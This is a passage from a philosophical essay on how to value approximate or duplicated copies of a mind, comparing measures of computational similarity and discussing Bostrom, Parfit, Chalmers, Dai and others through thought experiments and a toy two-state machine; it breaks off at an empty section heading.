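# Measuring the similarity of computations in order to value approximate copies of a mind

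## What is compared, and why it bears on value

On one widely held view, a mind is a computation, a pattern of steps that a brain carries out and that another machine could carry out just as well. If so, a mind can be copied like software, and the copies can be imperfect. A copy may contain a small error, or it may reach the same results by a shorter route. Valuing an imperfect copy requires some measure of how similar it is to the original, and computer science has several. Researchers can check whether two machines match step for step, measure how far they are from matching, count the bits needed to turn one program into the other, or look for states that both pass through on the way to an answer. These measures often disagree, so theories of value based on different measures can value the same copy quite differently.

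Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person who stores a backup once a year. A week after she dies in a parachuting accident, a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. She remembers nothing from those five months and has to retake a knitting course. With a ten-year-old backup the loss would be larger, and with one made when she was five it would look much more like a death. Schwitzgebel also considers faulty backups. Small faults seem acceptable, since people change in small, arbitrary ways from day to day, but huge ones would leave somebody who merely resembles Shriya.

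Suppose engineers at the firm that stores the backup alter it. One translates the file into another programming language. Another compresses it so that the restored mind would reach the same thoughts in fewer steps. A third corrects what looks like a typing error in the part that governs mood. Each version could run, but storage costs money, so somebody deletes one. How much value has the world lost?

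People tend to confuse three questions. *Sameness* is whether the variant is the same mind as the original. Promises and punishments seem to depend on it. For example, Schwitzgebel wonders whether the restored Shriya must give lectures that the earlier Shriya promised after the backup date. *Stand-alone value* is how good or bad it is for the variant to run when nothing like it runs anywhere else. *Added value* is how much the variant's run contributes when the original runs too.

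A Shriya restored as she was at age five may well not be the person who died, yet her life could be worth as much as anyone's. An exact copy of the adult Shriya would have the same stand-alone value as she has, but might add no value while she is alive. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines 100 identical simulations of our world running in sync, whose operators are nearly out of money. They can shut down 99 and keep one for certain, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of survivors is one either way, so the two options are equally good if every copy counts in full. Dai prefers the certain option, on the intuition that extra identical copies add little value. The view that two identical brains give rise to two experiences is called Duplication, and the view that they give rise to only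 one is called Unification. Dai leaves copies that are not fully identical for a fuller account.

*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, so deleting the original after a successful transfer need not frustrate any of them. Once the copies diverge, each acquires contents that the other lacks, and the potential harm of deleting one grows with their dissimilarity. The paper allows for exceptions: an agent may care about the survival of its own particular realization, and under theories that ground welfare in sentience, each realization may count separately. Estimating the harm of deleting a diverged copy requires some way to measure how dissimilar the copies are.

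Deleting the variant loses its added value if the original keeps running, and its stand-alone value if the variant was running and nothing similar survives. An unused backup is a different case. In Schwitzgebel's example, a villain secretly deletes Shriya's backup. Schwitzgebel judges that this wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs the backup. She loses a kind of insurance, even if the stored file had no value of its own.

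### Program, algorithm, function and run

In mathematics, a *function* pairs inputs with outputs. For example, one function pairs each whole number n with the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, so 4 gives 10. A *program* is a text that a machine can follow to compute a function. When n is 4, one program for this function adds 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, with running totals of 1, 3, 6 and 10. Another multiplies n by n + 1 to get 20, then halves it to get 10. These programs express two different *algorithms* for the same function. Renaming a variable in the adding program changes its text, but hardly anyone would call the result a new algorithm. A *run* is one physical execution of a program, so a laptop that executes the same program on Tuesday and Wednesday produces two runs.

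A *computation* is a program together with the steps it takes on given inputs, so two computations can differ while computing the same function. An *exact copy* is a second run of the same program on the same inputs, passing through the same states. A *near-variant* differs slightly from the original in its code, states or behaviour.

"Algorithm" is the hardest word in this list to define. If a third program adds from the top down (4, 7, 9, 10), it could count as the same adding algorithm or as a new one. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that are essentially the same. Two programs belong to the same set, for example, if they differ only in the order of two unrelated tasks, or if one writes out the last pass of a loop separately. Yanofsky concedes that where to draw the line "is really a subjective decision", and that different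 purposes call for different lines. Any useful division falls between treating every program as its own algorithm and treating all programs for the same function as one algorithm.

Other computer scientists have wanted a precise relation finer than "computes the same function". *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) discusses this demand and finds that Yanofsky's approach doesn't meet it, though it gives a pleasant theory for a limited class of programs. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of what happens as a program executes. Under this definition, two differently written programs that return a truth value unchanged express the same algorithm, but the top-down and bottom-up sums seem to be different algorithms because their running totals differ. Instead of a single relation,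 *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) proposes a family of equivalence relations, each of which captures "same algorithm" to some degree.

### Why value depends on how finely one divides computations

*Computationalism about value* is the view that what matters morally about a mind depends only on which computations physical things carry out. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory in which an agent's losses depend on which computations run, is one attempt to make this view exact. Much of the support for the view comes from the philosophy of mind. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, argues that most mental properties depend only on the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. If replacing neurons with chips that do the same local job could turn an experience of red into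 one of blue, someone could install a neural circuit alongside its silicon replacement and switch between them. Each switch would change the experience but not the system's processing, so the person could never notice. Chalmers considers this absurd and concludes that systems with the same causal pattern have the same experiences.

Drawing conclusions about value from this requires a further premise, that only what a mind's organisation determines about it matters morally. Someone who thinks that being the original, or being made of flesh, matters morally in itself will reject this premise. Anyone who accepts it has to say when two systems carry out the same computation.

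According to Chalmers, a physical system carries out a computation when its physical states can be mapped to the computation's formal states so that a physical state standing for one formal state reliably causes a physical state standing for the next. This must hold for every transition in the program, including those that never occur, so a wall does not run a word processor just because someone can label its states to match one. But a system can meet this condition for many computations at once. A brain carries out one at the level of neurons and coarser ones above that, and every physical object carries out the trivial computation with a single state. Chalmers accepts that no one mapping is canonical, and suggests that for minds the relevant level is fine enough to determine what causes behaviour, which in a brain probably means neurons or something higher.

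A computationalist about value therefore has to decide how finely to distinguish computations. If all programs with the same outputs count as one computation, then a giant lookup table that produces a person's every reply is worth as much as the person, though Chalmers cites such tables as systems that might lack a mind. If any difference in a program's text makes it a different computation, then adding a comment to Shriya's file creates a new person.

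*A Simulacrum of Revenge*, by the physicist Aguirre, illustrates this with a story. A djinn wants revenge on a human and simulates the human in agony, one moment after another. This is exhausting, so the djinn recodes the simulation using equivalent mathematics that gives the human's state at any chosen time directly, without calculating the times between. The djinn can now calculate a tenth of the moments, or just one, but worries whether a tenth of the suffering remains, or any. Chalmers's test gives at least part of an answer. The recoded version still produces the right numbers, but no earlier moment causes a later one, because each is calculated separately from the starting data. The suffering should remain if outputs are what matter, but it may be gone if the steps matter.

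### The machine M

A toy example can put numbers on such differences. Let M be a machine with two states, one showing the word "content" and the other "distress". At each clock tick, M moves from content to distress with probability 0.1, or from distress to content with probability 0.5, and otherwise stays in the same state. Each tick in content scores +1 and each tick in distress scores −1. Over a long run, the moves in the two directions balance, so 0.1 times the share of time in content equals 0.5 times the share in distress. M therefore spends five sixths of its time in content and one sixth in distress, and its long-run average score is 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 per tick.

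| Machine | How it differs from M | Long-run average per tick |
|---|---|---|
| M | – | 2/3 |
| SPLIT | two interchangeable content states replace the single one | 2/3 |
| NUDGED | 0.1 becomes 0.11 | about 0.639 |
| FLIPPED | the labels "content" and "distress" trade places | −2/3 |
| STORED | M's code sits in a compressed file that nobody runs | none, since no tick ever happens |

In SPLIT, both content states show the same word and lead to distress with the same probability, so an observer who sees only the display can never tell which one the machine is in. FLIPPED moves between states exactly as M does, but the state it is in most of the time shows "distress".

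M is an illustration, not a model of a mind. Chalmers considers machines like M, whose states are single labels without parts, too simple a formalism for cognition, because a brain's state has many interacting components. He also notes that most physical systems carry out some two-state cycle. M's scores represent value by stipulation, so that everyone can agree on the arithmetic.

### Distance, continuity and bounded change

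A *metric* assigns a distance to every pair of things. The distance is zero from a thing to itself and positive between different things. It is the same in both directions, and going through a third thing is never shorter than going directly. A *pseudometric* also allows a distance of zero between different things, which is often useful for comparing computations. Setting the distance between M and SPLIT to zero means treating the additional state as bookkeeping, so choosing a pseudometric includes deciding how finely to distinguish computations.

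Defining a distance involves many choices, as a recent example shows. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) considers rewriting rules that never change what any program computes, and measures each rule by the length of the shortest program for it. A chain of these rules turns one program into another. The distance between two programs is the largest rule length in the chain, using the chain that makes this largest length as small as possible. Renaming variables gives a small distance, while a real change of algorithm gives a larger one. The distance does not apply to M and NUDGED, because they behave differently, but a theory of value has to compare them too.

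A value function is *continuous* if, for any tolerance, however strict, there is some distance within which the value never changes by more than that tolerance. The claim that a mind's value should vary continuously with its algorithm has no content until someone specifies how to measure that distance. Even then, it excludes nothing under the most obvious measure, ordinary *edit distance*. Programs are finite strings of characters, and edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, so two different programs are always at least one edit apart. The only program within half an edit of M's code is M's code itself, so within that distance the value doesn't change at all, which satisfies any tolerance. Every value function is therefore continuous under edit distance, including one that gives a mind the value 1 if its code has an even number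 of characters and 0 if it has an odd number.

What people want from continuity here is a limit on the rate of change. A *Lipschitz bound* guarantees that value differs by at most a fixed multiple of the distance:

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

Here V is the value, d the distance and L the fixed multiple. Doubrovinski proves a similar bound for programs, though not for their value. If one subroutine is replaced by another that computes the same function, the distance between the old and new programs is at most the distance between the subroutines, plus a constant that does not depend on the rest of the program. For value, L must also be small enough to rule out abrupt changes. Under edit distance, the odd-or-even rule satisfies the bound with L = 1 but not with L = 0.01. If the bound holds with L = 0.01, a mind worth +1 and a mind worth −1 must be at least 200 edits apart.

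Even then, edit distance is a poor guide to value. Suppose M's code writes its labels as the letters C and D. NUDGED takes one added character and loses about 0.027 of value. FLIPPED takes two substitutions and loses 4/3, or 2/3 per edit, which is about 24 times the rate for NUDGED. SPLIT needs a new state with its own transitions, which takes many more characters, but it loses no value. Edit distance can be even more misleading for larger programs. Doubrovinski describes programs with two compartments and a one-character switch that decides which compartment runs, while the other has no effect. If one compartment contains a happy mind and the other a tormented mind, a one-character edit can replace the happy mind with the tormented one.

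Other distances do better within limited families of machines. Take all machines like M that leave the content state with some probability p, and let the distance between two of them be the difference in p. The long-run average is (0.5 − p)/(0.5 + p), so machines with probabilities p and q differ in value by |p − q| divided by (0.5 + p)(0.5 + q). The divisor is never below 0.25, so L = 4 works for the whole family. For M and NUDGED, the bound allows a difference in value of 0.04, and the actual difference is 0.027. Continuity is also a meaningful condition here, because p can change by arbitrarily small amounts. But this distance only covers machines that differ in p alone, which excludes SPLIT and FLIPPED.

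A theory of value that accounts for near-copies needs a distance between every pair of items it compares. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a proposal in population ethics, an additional experience is worth less as similar experiences accumulate, which requires a metric on types of experience. The proposal leaves open whether that metric can rest on an independent notion such as similarity, and for now treats it as a mathematical structure that produces the desired ethics. This is a reasonable way to design a theory, but it means that nobody can then cite the metric as evidence that the theory values near-copies correctly.

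## Thought experiments on exact, partial and unreliable copies

An exact copy of a computation is at distance zero from the original under any metric, so the choice of metric makes no difference to how similar they are. People still disagree about what the copy adds. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) defends Duplication, the view that two identical brains have two experiences, against Unification, the view that they have only one. He sets aside whether there would be one person or two, since one person might have both experiences.

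### Three arguments for counting two

Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so anyone who cares only about the amount of pain and pleasure has no reason to object. The same holds if somebody alters a healthy brain until it matches one already in pain. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torture could become less wrong because a copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else, and he takes this as a reason to accept Duplication. He thinks ethics can help settle this question about experience because its ethical consequences are part of what gives it content. Without them, asking whether there are one or two experiences might be a dispute about words.

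Another argument against Unification starts from current data suggesting that the universe is infinite. If it is, chance processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anybody does here. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure that would not have existed anyway. Bostrom rejects that conclusion, and therefore Unification. Duplication avoids the conclusion, because hurting somebody adds another experience of pain. But if infinitely many such experiences already exist, one more leaves their number infinite, so a theory that ranks outcomes by total pain still won't rank the outcome as worse.

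Bostrom's remaining argument is that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence in an infinite universe. Measurements put the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, which is left over from the Big Bang, at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly read 3.1 even if the true value is 2.7. A reading of 2.7 is still good evidence, because observers will see 2.7 far more often than 3.1 if 2.7 is correct. Under Unification, however, all identical observations amount to one experience, so each possible experience exists exactly once and the frequencies no longer depend on the true temperature. A Unificationist could try counting brains instead of experiences. Bostrom allows that replies of this kind may work, but expects them to be less natural than accepting Duplication.

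### Splitting a computer lengthwise

If copying a mind adds an experience, the new experience must appear at some point in the process. To find that point, Bostrom assumes that a powerful enough digital computer running the right program would have experiences. He imagines one made of copper wires, which runs a mind together with a virtual world for it to live in, and he splits each wire in four steps:

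1. Current flows along the wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a flat plane running down the length of the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. A thin sheet of insulation takes the place of the imaginary plane.
4. A cut through the insulation separates the two halves, which then move far apart.

Similar steps divide the memory and the logic gates, leaving two computers that run the same program. If Duplication is true, there is one experience at step 1 and two after step 4. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and step 4 only moves apart two machines that already work independently. Bostrom therefore places the doubling at step 3.

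The insulation doesn't change the actual currents, because none crossed the plane before it was added. It changes what would happen if something disturbed them. At step 2, if an obstacle blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around it through the lower half, but after step 3 it could not. If the two halves then received different inputs, each would compute its own result. The insulation has removed a counterfactual dependence between the halves, meaning a link that affects what would happen under other conditions but not what actually happens.

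So if the mind is in pain, sliding in the sheet doubles the pain without changing any signal. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists this among the challenges to digital consciousness, along with a version by Percy and Gomez-Emilsson in which the computer runs on water. This is less of a problem than it looks for a computationalist who follows Chalmers, because Chalmers already holds that the computation a system carries out depends partly on transitions that never occur.

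Counting minds also requires a rule about which collections of parts make up one machine. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, raises this problem for functionalism, the view that anything with the right functional organisation is a mind. If a mind has a duplicate far away, each component of one can be paired with its counterpart in the other, and each pair can be treated as a single component of a third system. This system counts as broken if the two members of any pair ever differ. Because they never differ, the third system has the same organisation and history as the original, so functionalism seems to imply that there are three minds, not two. If being part of a larger mind disqualified the two smaller ones, there would be only one.

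Bostrom's test suggests a reply, since the third system can't compute anything independently of the other two. But functionalism as Pruss states it doesn't include a requirement of independence. Such a requirement also can't simply rule out minds inside other minds. Pruss imagines a tiny conscious creature that reliably does the job of one small part of somebody's brain, and sees no reason why either the creature or the person should stop being a mind.

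### Two kinds of partial copy

The insulation in step 3 could go in gradually, and Bostrom argues that the result depends on how.

Engineers might insulate one component at a time. At first they double only single logic gates, whose outputs merge again before reaching the next gate. A single gate is too simple to have experiences, so no experience has doubled. As the doubled stretches of circuit grow, one of them eventually becomes extensive enough, for long enough, that it would have produced some experience on its own. That part of the experience now exists twice in full, though other parts may still exist only once.

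The engineers could instead run a very thin sheet through the whole circuit and slowly thicken it. Bostrom models a leaky sheet as a set of random switches, each of which lets a signal cross with probability P. The sheet insulates perfectly when P is 0 and effectively not at all when P is 1. If each switch is set once and stays that way, some components are insulated and others are not, as in the component-by-component case. If the switches keep resetting and P is high, signals usually cross, so the halves can't act independently.

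In rare runs, though, every switch might happen to block every signal. The halves would behave as if perfectly insulated, but only by luck. Bostrom is inclined to think that carrying out a computation takes some reliability, not just a lucky sequence of states. Reliability comes in degrees, so duplication may too. The whole experience would then exist twice to some degree, rather than one part doubling before another.

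### Unreliable gates and 0.85 of a mind

Rejecting Duplication doesn't avoid this puzzle, because it also arises with a single computer. An AND gate should output 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom imagines one that follows this rule with probability 0.99. A computer built from such gates will usually go wrong, because the chance that a thousand operations all come out right is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Bostrom asks about the lucky runs, in which every gate does what a perfect gate would have done.

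He separates this from a simpler kind of unreliability, in which a gate has a perfect core but a random device sometimes takes over. If the device never takes over, the computer carries out the program. If it takes over and happens to produce the right outputs, the computer arguably only mimics the program. The 0.99 gate has no perfect core, so when its output is correct, nobody can say whether the gate "really worked" that time.

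If the gates' reliability falls gradually from 1 to 0.5, their outputs end up unrelated to their inputs. The computer carries out the program at 1 but not at 0.5, even on a run in which all the outputs happen to match. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the whole experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability. It also can't disappear piece by piece, because the unreliability affects every part equally. He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly while its character stays the same, so a system could hold, say, 0.85 of a mind. A pain that dropped from 1 unit to 0.3 would feel the same to the subject, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has it than when two do.

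Bostrom gives no formula for the fraction. Let r be the probability that a gate follows its rule, and n the number of gate operations in the run. The quantity of experience might be 2r − 1, or it might be (2r − 1)ⁿ. Both formulas fall smoothly from 1 for perfect gates to 0 for random ones, which is all his argument requires. With r = 0.99 and n = 1,000, the first gives 0.98 and the second gives less than two billionths.

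### Whether experience has to change gradually

Bostrom infers a gradual change in the experience from a gradual change in the machine, but gradual changes can have sudden effects. Suppose the toy machine M's probability of leaving its content state rises slowly past 0.5. M then goes from spending most of its time in content to spending most of it in distress, although its average score barely changes. If Bostrom assumes that experience changes gradually, like M's average score, and not suddenly, like which state is more common, he assumes much of what he wants to show.

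He seems to allow a jump when engineers insulate the components one at a time. At some point, insulating one more gate makes a doubled stretch of circuit large enough to produce an experience, and that experience then exists twice. He could answer that the first experience to appear would be very slight, so the jump would be small. With unreliable gates, a jump would create or destroy the entire experience at once, which is much harder to accept.

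Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, argue against jumps more generally. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that somebody has together, such as the taste of cake and the warmth of tea. They consider a long series of tiny changes that turns something without a brain into a conscious being. There are four possibilities: it was conscious all along, it never became conscious, it became conscious at one exact moment, or at some stage the number of subjects was neither clearly zero nor clearly one. Few people will say that it was conscious before it had a brain, or that nothing is ever conscious. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find an exact moment unlikely, because even freezing water and snapping beams pass through intermediate stages when examined closely. They know of no published argument,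 within a scientific view of nature, that consciousness must always arrive in a single step.

A parallel series of cases joins two brains, one neural connection at a time, until they form a single subject. In another example, an AI system in orbit controls 200 robots, each with its own processor. The whole system is plausibly one subject if the connections are dense, but it may be 201 subjects if they are sparse. At some intermediate density, a count of 101 subjects would misleadingly suggest 101 ordinary people.

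Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish *intermediate* counts of subjects, which are exact fractions, from *indeterminate* counts, which have no exact value because there is no fact about whether, for example, the number is zero or one. They argue only that one or the other must sometimes occur. They admit it isn't obvious what would make something 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. Even if 1,000 units of some brain resource gave no subject and 2,000 gave exactly one, 1,500 would not necessarily give half a subject, because the relation might not be linear.

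Many people object that they can't imagine being part of a subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the demand to imagine this is contradictory, because it requires one definite answer to what it is like to be such a thing, when there is no one definite thing it is like. Their reply answers the objection that this is impossible, but it doesn't make any particular fraction more plausible.

Bostrom also considers the possibility that there is no fact about whether the unreliable computer carries out the program. He suggests that fractions could then make the ordinary concept of a mind more precise, letting people express truths that the old concept was too imprecise to express. But if people choose how to make the concept more precise, they could choose either of the formulas above, and a pain worth 0.98 under one would be worth almost nothing under the other. Smoothness alone would give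 them no moral reason to prefer either formula.

### Zuboff's single experience

Zuboff, in *One Self*, defends Unification with a story about two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Both receive the same stimulation, and one of them is yours. A scientist swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other. This surely doesn't move you to the other end of the table, and neither does swapping the second, third and fourth quarters. Yet the result is the same as if the scientist had picked up both brains and exchanged them, which would have moved you. Zuboff doubts that the way the brains were exchanged could decide where you are. He concludes that you were at both ends all along, having a single experience.

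He compares experiences to novels. A shop with two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* stocks one novel, and if one copy burns, the novel is still in the shop. In the same way, if a meteorite hits you as you read this sentence, your experience of reading it continues wherever in the universe an identical reader survives.

Bostrom replies that the swap is not a problem for Duplication. There are two experiences throughout, one for each lump of brain matter, whether or not people say the brains have changed places. Swapping two identical ashtrays a quarter at a time raises the same question about which is which, and nobody infers that there was only ever one ashtray. Zuboff treats the cases differently because, he says, a brain can be half here and half there, but nobody could say that of a subject or an experience. His argument therefore depends on the assumption that experiences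 never come in fractions. Bostrom denies this, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson leave open the possibility of fractional experiences.

Bostrom objects that if Unification is true, your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that already exists elsewhere. Zuboff needn't accept this, because on his view the single experience occurs fully in every brain that supports it, so nobody's experience stops.

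Zuboff also offers a statistical argument. Your existence was extremely unlikely if you could only have been one particular body, grown from one particular sperm and egg, but it required no luck if anybody conscious would have been you. He compares this to finding a thousand coins lying heads-up, which is strong evidence that they are double-headed. Critics can answer that somebody was bound to be born, and that whoever it was could have marvelled at their luck in the same way. If the argument works, it proves far more than Unification. Zuboff concludes that all conscious beings are one person, however different their experiences, and that self-interest should extend to all of them.

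A copy of *Huckleberry Finn* with one misprint is still *Huckleberry Finn*, and a thoroughly rewritten one isn't, but the analogy with a novel doesn't settle how many changes are too many. Zuboff doesn't need to settle this, because he ends up making the details irrelevant.

### One simulation for certain, or a gamble on a hundred

Dai's 2009 thought experiment offers a choice between keeping one of 100 identical simulations for certain and taking a 1% chance of keeping them all. Taken at face value, Dai's preference for certainty reveals little about what copies are worth. If n copies have value v(n), the certain option is worth v(1) and the gamble is worth 0.01 × v(100). Preferring certainty shows only that 100 copies are worth less than 100 times as much as one, so they could still be worth 99 times as much. A gamble with better odds would be more informative. For example, someone who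 is indifferent between keeping one copy for certain and a 50% chance of keeping all 100 values 100 copies at twice the value of one.

The discussion under *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* includes several other explanations of the preference. One commenter attributes it to risk aversion. Another replies that people avoid risks with money because their first $100 does them more good than their last. Applying this to copies requires explaining why the first simulation is worth more than the hundredth, which is the point in dispute. Risk aversion about value itself would avoid this objection, but including it in a theory of value is controversial.

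Self-interest also favours the certain option, which guarantees that some copy survives and leaves each inhabitant's own simulation with the same 1% chance of surviving. Another commenter recommends it even to people who are 99% sure that a surviving copy is no benefit to them, because they give up nothing for the guarantee. For somebody who mostly believes in Duplication, preferring the certain option may be a sensible hedge.

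One commenter doesn't share Dai's preference and finds it more horrible to doom 99 simulations for certain than to risk all 100 for a chance of saving everybody.

The best choice may also change if somebody else is running 50 more copies and will certainly keep running them. The table gives the expected value of each choice, counting one simulation's experiences as 1 and assuming that every distinct experience counts in full. It also includes an option from the discussion to shut down all 100 simulations and spend the money on a good time.

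| Choice | Duplication, no other copies | Unification, no other copies | Duplication, 50 elsewhere | Unification, 50 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one for certain | 1 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Gamble on all 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 51 | 1 |
| Shut down all 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

The commenter who proposed this variation finds it more reasonable to be indifferent between certainty and the gamble when 50 copies are safe elsewhere. That is consistent with both Duplication and Unification. But the commenter still thinks it worse to shut down all 100, and of the two views, only Duplication is consistent with that. Someone who shares this judgement and Dai's original preference could say that each further copy adds value, but less than the one before.

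Another contributor tries to save the intuition by limiting it to copies that are physically fairly close together. Computationalists about value can't easily accept this, since they think only the computations matter, not where they run.

Dai also asks whether the preference comes entirely from Unification, or partly from an ethical view that two identical streams of experience are not worth twice as much as one. These claims differ because someone can accept that there are two experiences and still care more about variety. One commenter, forced to eliminate eight people from a group of nine identical Bobs and one Alice, would keep Alice. Such a view is easier to hold about good lives than about Bostrom's brain in pain, because few people would excuse a second torture on the grounds that it adds no variety. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* treats two runs with the same contents as two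 candidates for having welfare, but with the same interests.

### From exact copies to different programs

Near-variants of M reveal a drawback of Unification that exact copies don't. Suppose each machine reads from the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. M leaves content when the next number is below 0.1, and NUDGED leaves it when the number is below 0.11. Both leave distress when the number is below 0.5. If both machines start in content, they stay in the same state until a number between 0.1 and 0.11 comes up while they are in content, which takes 120 ticks on average.

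If an experience depends only on the states a machine actually passes through, Unification counts one experience until the machines' states diverge and two afterwards. If it also depends on transitions that never occur, Unification counts two from the start, even if NUDGED's 0.11 were 0.1000001. On the second view, a second run of M adds nothing to the first, but a run of NUDGED adds its full long-run score of about 0.639 per tick, although that score is 0.027 lower than M's. Under Duplication, the same change makes only a small difference, since a second run of M adds 2/3 and a run of NUDGED adds about 0.639.

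A Unificationist could smooth out the jump by counting nearly identical experiences as nearly one experience, but that requires a measure of how similar different programs are. Bostrom's fractions can't provide one, because they depend on how reliably a machine carries out a given program. NUDGED is built from perfect gates and carries out its own program perfectly, so by that standard it counts as one whole mind, however similar it is to M.

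Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, suggests that the death of a duplicated AI might be more deathlike the more it differs from the surviving duplicate, so judgements about death may also depend on a measure of similarity. But he also imagines two duplicates who separated twenty years ago and have since led almost identical lives, and asks whether independent existence matters in itself. If it does, even a perfect measure of similarity would leave out part of what is lost when one of them dies.

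## Thought experiments and surveys on minds altered step by step

Changing a mind in small steps produces a series of minds, each slightly different from the last, from the original to somebody else. Philosophers have mostly used such series to ask when a person stops existing, but they are also relevant to how much is lost along the way.

### Parfit's three spectra

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, builds on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A surgeon who is about to cause you severe pain tells you that, during the pain, he will erase your memories, replace them with Napoleon's, and then give you Napoleon's character. None of these changes seems a good reason to stop dreading the pain, which suggests that you would still be there to feel it, even with no psychological link to your past.

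Parfit divides this operation among many switches and calls the range of cases the Psychological Spectrum. Each switch replaces a few memories or alters a trait. For example, the first two might make you more bad-tempered and leave you no longer upset at seeing people killed. No single switch seems able to end your existence, so we may be inclined to say that you survive them all. In the Physical Spectrum, scientists replace 1%, 50% or all of your cells with exact duplicates. Here too, most people find it least implausible that you survive throughout.

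The Combined Spectrum rules out that answer. In this case, scientists replace your cells with new ones based on a recording of Greta Garbo's body and brain at age 30. After a few replacements, you would enjoy acting and have eyes a little more like hers. At the far end, the scientists destroy you and build a replica of Garbo, who is clearly not you. So either one tiny replacement in the middle ends your existence, or in some cases there is no fact about whether the person who wakes up is you.

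Parfit finds the first option very hard to believe, because neighbouring cases differ so little and no experiment could locate the boundary. Asking the person who wakes up would not help, since believing that you are someone doesn't make it true. He concludes that "Will it be me?" is sometimes an empty question. Once you knew which cells and memories would remain, there would be nothing else to find out. He compares this to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and some of the same members. If no rule settles whether it is the same club, there is no further fact to discover.

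Parfit argues that even if people chose a boundary, an arbitrary line couldn't make one case as good as ordinary survival and the next as bad as death. Suppose the firm that stores Shriya's backup counts a restored mind as hers if it has at least 90% of her memories. That rule might be convenient for contracts, but it wouldn't be a reason to think a copy with 89.9% is worth far less than one with 90%.

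The Combined Spectrum assumes that small changes to a brain produce small changes in psychology. Parfit accepts that this could have been false. If an indivisible soul carried the mind, replacing a few cells might change somebody completely, and experiments could then reveal a real boundary. He thinks the evidence about brains counts against this. The same assumption is much less secure for software, because changing one character can alter everything a program does.

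### Connectedness and McMahan's discount

Parfit (1973) wrote that personal identity is all-or-nothing in its logic but has degrees in its nature. *Psychological connectedness*, which comes in degrees, is the holding of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an act that fulfils an earlier intention, or a belief or desire that persists. Parfit calls connectedness strong if, over any day, there are at least half as many links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. *Psychological continuity* requires only overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of sixty may therefore be continuous with herself at twenty even if she remembers almost nothing from any particular day at that age.

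Psychological continuity and connectedness can differ greatly for near-variants of a mind. If a clinic turned somebody into Garbo by flipping a few switches a day, each day's person would be strongly connected to the previous day's. The final person would then be continuous with the original, if unusual causes count, but would have no direct connection to them. Any rule that treats minds as the same when they are "close enough" faces this problem, because A can be close enough to B, and B to C, while A is too far from C. Connectedness can be a matter of degree, and Parfit considers it the more important of the two relations.

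McMahan, in *Utilitarianism and Interests*, turns degrees of connection into a rule. The strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how large the good will be and how strongly the person is now related to the self who will receive it. He gives no formula, but the simplest version multiplies the two:

interest now = size of the future good × strength of the connection

If a woman's connection to herself is 0.9 next year and 0.3 in forty years, her interest in a benefit worth 10 is 9 if it comes next year and 3 if it comes in forty years.

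McMahan uses the rule to explain why death soon after a life begins seems less bad for the victim than death in early adulthood. If each year of life is worth 1, a fetus that would have lived for eighty years loses 80 and a twenty-year-old who would have lived for sixty more loses 60, so without a discount the fetus suffers the greater misfortune. If the fetus's average connection to its future is 0.01 and the adult's is 0.5, the discounted values are 0.8 and 30, so the adult has the stronger interest in going on living.

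This rule discounts the earlier person's stake in the good but leaves the value of the good unchanged. Someone near the Garbo end of the spectrum may have a life worth 40, even if the person who entered the operating room had an interest of only 2 in it. Shriya can therefore use the rule to decide how much to care about a future variant of herself, but not to work out the variant's stand-alone value.

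A single number for the strength of the connection may also be too simple. McMahan imagines someone's brain staying conscious as it loses all its memories, beliefs and desires, with torture following at once. He thinks it would be rational to fear the torture, although the same bare continuity of consciousness would give little or no reason to care about distant benefits. If so, a mind that is changing should discount the good and bad ticks of a machine like M differently.

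Philosophers also disagree about which links count. Parfit thinks being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. McMahan requires the links to hold within the same functioning brain matter, so a perfect replica has zero connection to the original. If an AI likewise has to keep the same hardware, even yesterday's backup would preserve nothing that matters to Shriya in this self-interested way.

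Small early differences make the rule harder to apply. In one of McMahan's examples, a pregnant woman declines folic acid supplements, and her child develops spina bifida, a spinal defect. Had she taken them, the same child would have been born without it but grown up with different friends, work and values. The adult with spina bifida may rationally prefer her actual life, because the better life would have been like somebody else's. The two versions start out nearly alike and end up very different, so the measured distance between them depends on when someone compares them.

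### Replacing neurons with chips

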